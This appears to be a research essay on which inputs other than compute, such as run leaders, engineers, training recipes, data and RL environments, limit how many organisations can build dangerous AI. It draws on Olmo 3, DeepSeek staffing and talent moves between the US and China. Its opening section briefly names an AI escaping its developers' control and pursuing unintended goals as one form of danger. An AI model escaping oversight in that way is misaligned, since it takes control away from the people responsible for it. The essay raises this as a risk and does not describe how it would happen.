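# Barriers other than compute to building dangerous AI systems

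## What it takes to build a capable AI system

Almost all capable AI systems today are large neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text and then trained further to follow instructions, solve problems and use software. The best-known input is compute, the processing power used to train, test and run a model, measured in operations (FLOP) or money. A developer also needs people who can run the training, data to train on, a recipe (the written specification of the data, algorithm, settings and order of stages) and, for the later stages of training, practice tasks with a way to score them. Any of these other inputs becomes a barrier when a developer cannot quickly buy it. As the compute needed for a given level of capability gets cheaper, who can reach that level depends more on these other inputs.

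"Dangerous" here describes two kinds of AI system. A general system, which can handle most intellectual work, is dangerous if someone could misuse it to do serious harm, such as attacking infrastructure or planning a weapon, or if it could escape its developers' control and pursue goals they never intended. A narrow system is dangerous in only one field. The usual example is a model trained on genetic or protein sequences, which might help someone design a pathogen.

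The number of developers able to build such systems matters because each additional one adds another chance of deliberate misuse, or of a first mistake that nobody can correct. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that at least one of $N$ developers causes one in a given year is $1 - 0.99^N$, which is about 5% for five developers and about 40% for fifty. Real developers are neither independent nor equally careful, and having more of them can also mean more outside scrutiny and less power in any one company's hands. But a cautious leader offers little protection against a careless follower who reaches the same level two years later. It is therefore more important to find out who can reach a fixed level of capability at all than who is ahead.

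### From raw text to a finished model

Frontier developers, those whose best model is among the most capable, publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes nearly everything, which makes its Olmo 3 a good example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They are much less capable than frontier models, but their training stages are broadly the same as those larger developers use.

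The team first assembled training data from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, containing 252.6 billion documents. Crude filters for spam, foreign-language pages and pages full of symbols removed about 85% of these. Removing exact copies, near copies and repeated boilerplate cut the remaining 39 billion or so to 9.7 billion. The team sorted these into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and added scientific PDFs, code and mathematics. To choose the proportions, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a regression to predict test scores from the mixture, and solved for the mixture with the best predicted score. The final mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), three quarters of them from web pages. This stage mostly takes engineers' time and their judgement about which data help. The raw data were free to anyone,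 which is not true of all training data.

Pre-training comes next and is the longest stage. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability $p$ to the token that did come next, the penalty is $-\log p$, and the training software adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason. The larger Olmo 3 was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in about 45 days, using 512 and later 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Compute is the main input, but this stage also requires know-how. The 45 days include restarts after crashes, and the team needed custom software to reach about 41% of the chips' theoretical speed.

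The team then trained the model for a day and a half on the best of the earlier text plus many problems in mathematics and code, a phase it calls mid-training. The model's average score rose from 48.4 to 69.7 on the team's mathematics tests and from 29.8 to 39.7 on its coding tests. The extra tokens were less than 4% of what the model had already seen, which suggests how much can depend on knowing what data to include. The team finished the base model with about one more day of training on long documents.

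A base model can reliably do little except continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent (a model that carries out multi-step work with tools such as a code editor or a web browser). It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and good examples are the scarce input at this stage. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, the team used about 2.25 million examples. Most of the answers came from other developers' models, which is a form of distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

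Next the team trained Olmo on pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse, to shift it towards the better. Olmo got worse when they simply trained it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but it improved when they paired those answers with much poorer ones from a tiny Qwen model and trained it on the contrast. An outsider with the same data and chips but without this know-how could easily have concluded that the data were useless.

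The last training stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards whatever scored well. For each question the model writes a group of answers and a grader scores each one. If answer $i$ scores $r_i$ and the group's average is $\bar r$, the answer's "advantage" is

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

and the algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. Say that two answers out of eight are right, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each right answer then gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero, the group carries no signal and the software drops it. A developer therefore needs tasks at the edge of what the model can already do, and there is no fixed stock of those, because the edge moves as training goes on.

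Reinforcement learning (RL) needs graders as well as tasks, and the two together make up an RL environment. Olmo 3's environments are simple, each consisting of a question and a checker. A program compares mathematical answers with the known result, code is run against test cases, small functions check whether an answer kept to the constraints in the question, and a second language model grades open conversation. An environment for training an agent may have to imitate a whole computer with its files and programs, and building good ones is a separate expense. The Olmo team's first RL run took about five days, at least one of which they lost to instability. They later continued the run for 21 more days on 224 chips, and the score on one hard test of instruction-following rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Performance was still rising when they ran out of compute and stopped.

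Developers need evaluation throughout this work to tell which of two recipes is better. Only small test models take little enough compute to train by the dozen, but they often score no better than chance on difficult benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues therefore measured how much probability a small model assigned to the correct answer, which shows progress long before the model gets anything right. Evaluation took between 10 and 20% of their compute while they developed the reasoning recipe.

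Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. The paper lists some thirty core contributors among more than sixty authors.

### Why experiments take most of the compute

The $2.75 million paid for a single run of a recipe that the team had already worked out on smaller models. Working out the recipe cost much more. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) used to develop and train the whole Olmo 3 family. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours. Development, meaning trial runs, comparisons of settings and failed runs, took 6.85 million, or 82% of the total. At the same $2 an hour, the two together cost nearly $17 million, excluding another 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip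 to generate synthetic data.

Developers have to experiment because there is little theory to predict which settings will work. Ettinger and colleagues report that they had to run several experiments to find good settings for each base model in post-training, particularly for RL. Each added stage brings its own choices, and so another round of trials. Morrison and colleagues found that development made up 68.5% of the compute for pre-training and more than 91% for every stage of post-training. The pre-training share is lower because the final run is so large that it outweighs many small tests. For an earlier and simpler generation of Olmo models, the overall share was about half.

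A team has to experiment more when it has less existing work to copy. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the training logs of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Moshi contains a fairly standard language model, and developing that part took about 6.5 times as much compute in total as its final training run. For the main speech model, which was of a new kind, the multiple was about 40. Of the 3,534 runs in the logs, 1,472 failed. This is one project, and the ratios may not carry over to others, but a higher multiple for the newer kind of model is what one would expect.

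The pattern seems to hold for companies too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The figures were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclose their spending. These numbers are rougher than the Olmo ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built the OpenAI estimate from press reports and its own guesses at training costs. All three figures are also shares of spending, which may understate final runs' share of computation because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Still, the OpenAI estimate would have to be very far off for final runs to have taken most of the company's research compute spending.

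Another developer trying to build a given model without its recipe would have to spend several times the advertised cost. If that developer obtained the recipe, it could avoid most of this spending, so the recipe would be worth more than the chips needed for the final run.

### Leading, following and adapting

How much of this an organisation needs depends on what it is trying to do. Pushing the frontier takes all of it, in quantities that very few organisations have. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its budget for 2025. Much of such a budget goes on finding out which ideas work at scale. A leader cannot learn this from rivals' publications, because no rival has worked at that scale yet.

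A developer trying to match what another has already achieved knows that it is possible and usually has strong hints about how to do it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the models that reason at length, several developers built similar models within months, some with several times less training compute.

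It is less clear how much trial and error copying saves a follower. If copying replaced experiments, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that prediction, but it falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded. Z.ai's 12.3% hardly fits. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Both companies are also trying to keep up with an advancing frontier. A follower aiming only for a fixed level of capability would have less to discover each year as more of what it needed was published, so the two companies' budgets probably overstate what such a follower would need.

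Pre-training a modest model is already cheap. *EngGPT2* (2026) puts the full training of a recent open model at about 250,000 GPU-hours and €500,000, nearly all of it for pre-training. The total compute was $5.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates about seventy times as much, $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025. The €500,000 figure should therefore not be read as the price of a dangerous system.

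A developer can avoid pre-training from scratch by adapting an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Morrison and colleagues report that the final runs for the larger Olmo 3 base, including the round of fine-tuning that all versions share, took 1.12 million GPU-hours. Turning it into a reasoning model took about 97,000 more, and turning it into an ordinary assistant took about 7,000, well under 1% of the base's total. Heavier adaptation takes more compute, but the amount is of a similar order. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists GPU-hours that add up to about 53,000 for a model built by continued pre-training, which means resuming the pre-training of an existing model. The RL run in the released version accounts for 763 of those hours.

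Those figures again cover only final runs, and the list for the Indic model expressly leaves out tests and discarded attempts. With experiments included, RL for the Olmo 3 family used about 1.4 million GPU-hours, roughly as many as the final training of both base models combined. So an adapter needs very little compute if it already has a working post-training recipe, but finding one alone may take as much compute as the pre-training it skipped. The adapter also depends on someone else releasing a strong enough base model. For now, that dependence mainly delays the adapter. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI expected frontier capabilities to become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

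## When a missing input limits how many can build

If compute keeps getting cheaper, it seems to follow that more and more organisations will be able to build dangerous systems. The argument has three steps:

1. The cost of the compute needed for any fixed level of capability falls over time.
2. Whoever can pay for that compute can buy or copy everything else.
3. So money and intent alone limit how many organisations can reach that level.

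There is good evidence for the first premise, although nobody knows the rate precisely. The second premise is much less clear. In its favour, researchers publish much of what they find, engineers change employers, and companies sell chips and some kinds of data. But frontier developers keep many of their methods secret, and assembling a working team takes time even with the money to hire one. An organisation that could afford the chips but had no working recipe for reinforcement learning might be stuck for a month or for a decade. The longer such organisations stay stuck, the further the second premise is from the truth.

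### How fast the price of a fixed level falls

In 2017 it cost more than \$1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. By 2021 it cost \$5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain falls like this one with a simple model, in which money buys compute and compute buys performance. In a longer version of the paper (2023), they write the performance a developer gets for $i$ dollars as

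$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where $f_h$ converts dollars into operations and $f_a$ converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. Chips for machine learning have given about twice as many operations per dollar every two years, and better algorithms get more out of each operation.

These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more organisations can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which also helps the leaders. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, and a "Capability X" that a model gains once its performance passes a threshold. The large investor is the first to train a model with Capability X, followed by the smaller company and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has a more capable model, so access has widened but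 nobody has caught up with the leader.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art general model at hundreds of millions of dollars and says such costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. But according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a developer could now spend single-digit millions to replicate a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023.

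How long a given organisation has to wait depends on the rate of decline. If a level costs $C$ today, an organisation has a budget of $B$, and the cost falls by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln g}$$

Researchers disagree widely about $g$, even leaving aside cheaper chips. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute raises capability when the recipe stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better recipes. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but their results ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall, depending mostly on which Llama family they used.

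The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to catch up to a given capability level falls. For each of several levels, it fits a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median result was a sixteenfold fall each year, and a weighted average gave sixtyfold. The post settles on about twentyfold for the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold, but it holds the data and the model's size fixed, so its figure leaves out any gain from better data.

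Suppose an organisation can afford a hundredth of what a level costs today. Its wait would then be:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 9.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2.0 years |
| MIRI | 20× | 1.5 years |

These figures, except Gundlach's, suggest that a lack of compute alone would delay this organisation by only two or three years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that if the trend went on long enough, someone might train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip, and governments could no longer control such models by controlling compute.

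These rates may be too fast for an outsider. Anyone who buys a new chip benefits from better hardware, but a developer benefits from better algorithms or data only if it knows the algorithms or has the data. Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that everyone has equal access to improvements, and they list proprietary advances among the model's limitations. Epoch AI thinks that better data, including synthetic data and the outputs of stronger models, may account for much of the measured progress. An organisation that relied on cheaper chips alone, with performance per dollar doubling every two years, would wait about 13 years for a hundredfold fall in cost. So the version of premise 1 in which costs fall quickly already assumes much of premise 2.

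The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability may also fall more slowly as that level comes within reach of smaller budgets. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. Much of the rest seems to come from a few changes whose benefit grows with compute. The largest is the switch to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, from an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If this holds generally, rates measured while leaders were scaling up will overstate how fast the compute needed for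 a fixed level keeps falling. But the experiments stopped at about $10^{18}$ FLOP, far below any modern frontier model, so it's hard to know how much weight to put on this.

### What counts as a barrier

An input is a barrier if a developer needs it to reach the level in question, many organisations that can pay for the compute don't already have it, and neither money nor some other input can replace it quickly.

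A missing input limits how many developers can build a dangerous system only if it is necessary, hard to get, and has no substitute. Many important inputs don't meet all three conditions. The web pages used to train Olmo 3 were essential, but anyone could download them. Worked examples for fine-tuning are scarce if experts have to write them, but the Olmo team got most of the answers in its examples from other developers' models. A technique may also be hard to get but unnecessary, because it improves a product without helping it reach a dangerous level of capability.

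*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that compute comes before the other barriers, because large-scale training is not feasible without it. This shows that compute is necessary, but not whether an organisation that has it can get the other things it needs.

What counts as "quickly" depends on how useful a delay is. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, use the term "critical period" for the time between a leading developer first reaching a capability and many groups with fewer resources reproducing it. Governments can use this time to build defences or restrict other things an attacker would need. An extra year is valuable if the critical period would otherwise last a year, but much less so if nobody uses the time.

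Some barriers exclude an organisation altogether, while others only delay it. If the only holder of irreplaceable data refuses to share it, other organisations are shut out for as long as the refusal lasts. A skill that takes three years to learn only causes a delay. The same barrier can delay one organisation and exclude another. A government that lacks engineers can pay to train them, but a small criminal group that cannot advertise for staff might never find any.

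Delays do not simply add up either. While an organisation waits for compute to get cheaper, it can recruit people and collect data. If it can do everything at once, its total wait is just the longest of the separate waits:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{compute}}, T_{\text{team}}, T_{\text{data}}, T_{\text{environments}})$$

Suppose an organisation needs three years to build a team and already has every other input except compute. If the compute is four years away, the missing team adds no delay. If cheaper compute cuts that to one year, the organisation still has to wait three years, two of them because of the team. The other inputs therefore matter more as compute gets cheaper, even if they become no harder to get. The formula gives too short a wait when one step has to follow another. For example, a team cannot practise reinforcement learning on a large model until it has one.

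### How barriers combine

The number of organisations that can get through several barriers depends on how much the groups that get through each one overlap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 organisations could pay for the compute to reach some dangerous level. Of these, 50% can assemble a capable team, 25% can get the data and 40% can get the environments for reinforcement learning.

If passing one test says nothing about passing the others, the number that pass all three is

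$$200 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.4 = 10$$

But if the same organisations tend to pass every test, so that the 50 with the data also have a team and environments, then 50 qualify. That is five times the earlier figure, even though the pass rates are the same.

Now suppose that a team becomes easy to get, perhaps because universities train many more engineers or AI systems take over their work. In the first case the number of able organisations doubles to 20. In the second it stays at 50, because every organisation that lacked a team lacked the data as well. The table shows what happens if any one of the three barriers disappears:

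| Barrier removed | Tests independent | Same organisations pass every test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 |
| Team | 20 | 50 |
| Data | 40 | 80 |
| Environments | 25 | 50 |

In the right-hand column, the data barrier is the only binding one, meaning the only one whose removal alone would let more organisations in. Removing it would let in only 30 more, because only 80 have environments. Similarly, a government that tried to keep the number down by making engineers harder to hire would stop nobody in that column until fewer than 50 organisations could assemble a team.

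Real organisations are probably somewhere between the two columns, and I would guess nearer the right-hand one.

A company with enough money and standing to attract engineers can usually license data and commission environments too. A hospital group with excellent medical records but no machine-learning staff is one exception. In the extreme case, the 50 organisations with data and the 80 with environments could be entirely different, so that none would qualify. Partnerships would then matter a great deal, because two organisations could each supply what the other lacks.

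Separate estimates for talent, data and environments are not enough to work out how many organisations could build a dangerous AI system. Multiplying the shares of organisations that have each input gives too low a figure whenever the same organisations tend to have all three.

### Whether compute matters more than everything else

The strongest rival view is that compute decides who can compete and other barriers are secondary. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 essay from Epoch AI, defends this view. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The essay concludes that developers with so much less compute probably could not make up for the gap by using it more efficiently.

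An efficiency gain narrows the gap between a poorer developer and a richer one only if it helps the poorer one more. Scarcity gives the poorer developer a reason to invent more efficient methods, but this takes experiments, which need compute, and some of the best inventions help most at large scale. It could instead copy the leaders, as several developers did with reasoning models. But the leaders can copy back, and a new training run might take three months, during which they move further ahead. Training on the outputs of the leaders' models looks more promising, though Epoch AI guesses that this narrows a tenfold gap without closing it.

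Epoch AI calls its evidence limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that would change the answer. Its argument is persuasive about competition at the frontier, where the level needed to compete keeps rising, but it does not settle who can reach a fixed level later. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute that a level requires today. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, and the follower has access to the improvements behind that fall, it reaches the level in one year. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it takes about two years. The follower can then build the system, even though the leader may have multiplied its own budget and be as far ahead as before.

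The essay's own comparison of open-weight models with the frontier shows a roughly constant lag in capability. A company with a constant lag is failing to catch up with the market leaders, but anyone worried about a particular dangerous capability should note that open-weight developers have kept reaching levels the leaders passed earlier. The leaders' newer models might help defend against the older capability. Heim and Pilz suggest this for cybersecurity, but they also warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker.

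A lead in compute may not preserve a large lead in performance. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one that always spends \$1,000. Each further increase in compute reduces a model's prediction error by less, so in this comparison the richer developer's advantage eventually becomes small. But the comparison assumes that both developers have the same distribution of training data and the same improvements in algorithms, which a real developer with \$1,000 might not be able to get.

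Epoch AI's claim that better methods probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the compute is also about replacing compute with other things. Premise 2 instead requires that an organisation with enough compute can get the people, methods, data and environments it lacks. Both could be true, and then falling compute costs would let almost everyone who could pay for the compute build a dangerous system. If Epoch AI is right and premise 2 is wrong, some organisations will be able to afford the compute for a dangerous system years before they can build one.

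## How few people can lead a large training run, and where they go

An organisation that can pay for the compute still needs people who know how to use it. How scarce they are depends on how broadly one defines them. *归国者*, a Business Times article on researchers returning to China, reports an estimate by China's human-resources ministry that the country is short of more than five million AI specialists. At the other extreme, a venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* in early 2025 repeated a remark that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model.

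These figures cover different jobs. A run leader can take a large training run from the choice of recipe to a finished model, and decides what to do when something goes wrong. Engineers prepare the data, write the software that keeps thousands of chips busy, and monitor the run. Other researchers look for new methods.

One project at Google involved all three. Vlad Feinberg, who leads an area of pre-training at Google DeepMind, described it in a June 2026 interview with The Peterman Post, *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead*. Gemini 2.0 Flash had to answer quickly because Google Search would use it. The team wanted a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more parameters than an ordinary model but uses only some of them for each token. The parameters would not fit in one chip's memory, and spreading the experts (separate blocks of parameters) over many chips would be slow because tokens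 would have to travel between chips at every layer.

Geng Yan, who worked for Feinberg, and several colleagues proposed giving each chip whole layers instead. One chip could then process a new part of the user's request while the next chip worked on an earlier part, so the traffic between them added little delay. This was a new use of a known method. Feinberg ran the technical comparison that settled whether to commit to the design, which is a run leader's job. Engineers then had to keep the training going for 40 days.

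One could count run leaders by listing everyone who has had technical responsibility for a completed run above a given size, but nobody publishes such a list. Engineers are easier to count because some developers' papers list each author's role. One could count the people who find new methods by tracing the techniques that several developers now use back to whoever proposed them, but secrecy makes this difficult. Citations are a poor substitute because they measure only published work.

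### Counting run leaders

The remark about 100 people is weak evidence. The Brookings writer heard it from an unnamed "accomplished AI technologist" and does not say when they spoke or where the number came from. The writer also says that the number has grown since.

The remark is about the state of the art, which keeps advancing. Someone who led a state-of-the-art run in 2023 can presumably still train a model as good as that one, even if they couldn't lead a frontier run today. The number of people who can train a model of any fixed capability should therefore rise over time, while the number who can lead a frontier run might stay near 100 for years.

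Feinberg told The Peterman Post that "we probably had five people on the rotation" for a Gemini pre-training run. They worked in shifts between Paris and Mountain View, checking that training stayed stable and that data arrived fast enough, and quickly fixing any gap in the data that left chips idle. They did not have to invent the recipe or write all the software during the 40 days of the run, because the company had already done the rest of the work. The figure therefore does not show that five people could pre-train a Gemini model on their own.

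TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, a summary of an interview with the model's head of pre-training, reports that about 200 researchers worked on it. That figure is second-hand, and it is unclear who counts as a researcher. Still, a model could have 200 people developing it and five taking turns to watch it train.

Multiplying the number of organisations by the number of likely run leaders in each gives a rough estimate of how many people can lead a large training run. A recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) thinks that about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on pre-training. The Brookings writer names eight developers outside China (OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Databricks, xAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta), which brings the total to about 20 organisations.

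The best public evidence of how many people at each company can lead a large training run comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, examined the author lists of DeepSeek's first five main papers. The R1 paper names 18 "core contributors" among its 194 authors. The five papers have 223 authors in total, and 31 of them worked on all five. Zegart and Johnston call these 31 the Key Team.

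| Assumed run leaders per organisation | Where the number comes from | Total for 20 organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rotation for Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 |
| 18 | Core contributors to DeepSeek-R1 | 360 |
| 31 | DeepSeek's Key Team | 620 |

The higher figures are probably too high for each organisation, since a person can contribute to every paper without being able to run the whole project. But the list of 20 leaves out start-ups, universities and people who have stopped training large models. A few hundred people seems a reasonable guess, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

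### How many engineers a run needs

DeepSeek's V3, the model it built R1 on, had 197 authors. Zegart and Johnston report that 148 of them worked only in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation, and 17 in business and compliance, and that two had mixed roles. The research and engineering group for V2, seven months earlier, had 105 people. Olmo 3, a much weaker model, had about 30 core contributors.

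Author lists may include people who helped for only a week and omit others who did a lot of work. DeepSeek's first paper listed 86 authors and separately named 53 non-authors who worked in annotation, design, business and compliance. Forty of those 53 became authors on later papers. An author list also shows how many people a company used, which may be more than it needed.

DeepSeek has grown since, but not enormously. The Hoover Institution, where Zegart works, published an update in June 2026 covering seven papers and 356 authors. *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026), an article about how few DeepSeek staff leave to found companies, reports that the company still has only a few hundred employees. A team of roughly 150 to 200 technical people seems to have been enough to build a model close to the frontier of its time.

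Engineers for such a team are in short supply, but people from other areas of software can move into the work fairly easily. Feinberg sees "voracious demand" at every frontier developer for people who can write kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. He also thinks much of the work is ordinary distributed-systems engineering. One of his colleagues, Nate Lintz, moved from Google Search and now handles much of the team's work on making Flash models efficient to run.

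Feinberg offered interviews to strangers who completed a set of exercises that included building a transformer and doing the mathematics used to choose a model's size. He received a response within about a week. Completing exercises does not prove that someone can debug a run on ten thousand chips. Still, an organisation with money and a few experienced people who can teach could probably turn good software engineers into a training team, although finding those experienced people is harder.

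### What the pay shows

Frontier developers pay a few people very large sums. Meta began offering nine-figure deals in mid-2025, according to Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer*, and a Brookings writer mentions packages of \$5 million or more a year for standout researchers. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around \$350,000, compared with \$100,000 to \$200,000 for junior researchers at DeepSeek.

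Reports of top pay in China differ. ChinaTechNews puts it at 20 million yuan (\$2.8 million) a year. The press reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had offered 100 million yuan to Guo Daya, one of the main developers of DeepSeek-R1. *В Китае усилилась конкуренция за специалистов в сфере ИИ* (Воробьева, 2026) reports that a ByteDance executive denied the sum but said staff could in theory earn hundreds of millions of yuan after four years if they exercised their options.

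Such high pay is better evidence of the size of the leading companies' budgets than of whether a follower needs these people to build a strong model. A researcher who made OpenAI's \$50 billion of compute for 2026 1% more productive would be worth \$500 million to the company that year, even if it could have built much the same model without them. An organisation with a hundredth of the compute would gain a hundredth as much from the same person.

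Many companies and governments could afford a follower's payroll, though it is large. Five leaders at \$5 million each and 150 engineers at \$350,000 each would cost about \$78 million a year. At DeepSeek's junior rates, the engineers would cost \$15 million to \$30 million instead of \$53 million. Either payroll is well below the hundreds of millions of dollars that a state-of-the-art model costs to develop.

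Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that money and resources are easy to obtain, and that keeping the team stable is the company's greatest risk and perhaps its only real challenge, according to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026). He said he was sure to succeed in building human-level AI if he could keep the team together. Liang made a similar point at a meeting with investors, where he had a reason to stress it because some of them might otherwise have encouraged his staff to leave and found companies. But he has also acted on it by giving important staff options in a company valued at more than 500 billion yuan.

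### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek's example suggests that other countries can produce run leaders without luring them away from American companies. In the Hoover Institution's update, 145 of the 271 DeepSeek authors with known affiliations, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had been affiliated with an American institution at some point.

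The underlying data have problems. Zegart and Johnston took each author's history from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that can confuse people who share a name. Their list of American affiliations includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a children's charity, where DeepSeek's engineers are unlikely to have worked. They also count Wang Bingxuan, a member of the Key Team, among researchers who went to the United States and stayed, but 冯 reports that he left DeepSeek for the Chinese company Tencent in late 2025.

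In the 2025 study, 14 of the 28 Key Team members with known affiliations had worked only in China. In the update, the figure was 10 of 31. These should be the same people, since anyone who worked on all seven papers also worked on the first five. It is unlikely that four of them began working abroad within a year, so the difference probably comes from changes in the database.

Mistakes of this kind mostly add foreign jobs that an author never held. The true share of people who trained only in China may therefore be higher than 53.5%, which strengthens the main conclusion. The same mistakes cast doubt on the finding that the 80 authors with American ties are the most cited, because some of those citations may belong to other people with the same names.

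The study also finds that 70.3% of authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This doesn't show that most Chinese researchers who go abroad come back, because the sample includes only people who had worked on a paper for a Chinese company. It leaves out nearly everyone who took a job in California and stayed there.

*The Economist* avoided this problem by starting from researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It found that the share of Chinese AI researchers with graduate degrees from abroad who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to *The Business Times*.

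The numbers for experienced staff are smaller. Three headhunters told the *Financial Times* that they had helped more than 30 researchers move from the United States to China in the year to April 2026, compared with fewer than ten the year before. 이 relays these figures in *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*. The headhunters do not see every move, and the increase may reflect growth in their business. But even 30 people a year is a lot if only a few hundred in the world can lead a large training run.

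Several of those who returned went straight into senior positions. Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance in February 2025 to lead basic research in Seed, its AI division. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent that December, and Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning for Gemini, joined Alibaba in January 2026. All three companies were already training large models, so these moves probably made them better at it without increasing the number of organisations able to train such models.

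### New organisations or the same few

Most of the movement inside China also looks like reshuffling. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed in a year and that roughly 30 of them went to Tencent. In *AI人才3次大迁徙* (徐, 2026), Zhao Jie, a headhunter, describes companies hiring pre-training staff from one rival after another, first Baidu and then a group of six start-ups.

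DeepSeek's losses are the easiest to follow. 冯 lists four prominent departures between late 2025 and April 2026:

- Luo Fuli went to Xiaomi, to run its MiMo laboratory.
- Wang Bingxuan went to Tencent.
- Ruan Chong went to a self-driving company as chief scientist.
- Guo Daya went to ByteDance, as one of the leaders of its work on agents.

Only Luo's move to Xiaomi might have helped to create another capable organisation, because Tencent and ByteDance already had large teams and a self-driving company is unlikely to train a general language model. Xiaomi, best known for its phones, was a newer entrant, but it had other staff too, and one hire cannot explain whatever it achieved.

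All four were members of the Key Team, so DeepSeek lost at least 13% of its most consistent contributors in about half a year. Average retention can hide such losses, and DeepSeek's overall turnover looks much lower. The report on its V4 model, released in April 2026, marks ten of nearly 300 authors as having left, according to 万. Departures have since become rare, which 冯 attributes partly to the options.

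DeepSeek still finished V4 after the departures. The people who left may have done much of their work on it first, but the company had enough others to carry on. When a run leader changes jobs, the new employer gains their experience, and the old one usually keeps colleagues who have done the same work. A move to a newcomer can therefore increase the number of organisations able to carry out a large run, though a move to an established rival does not.

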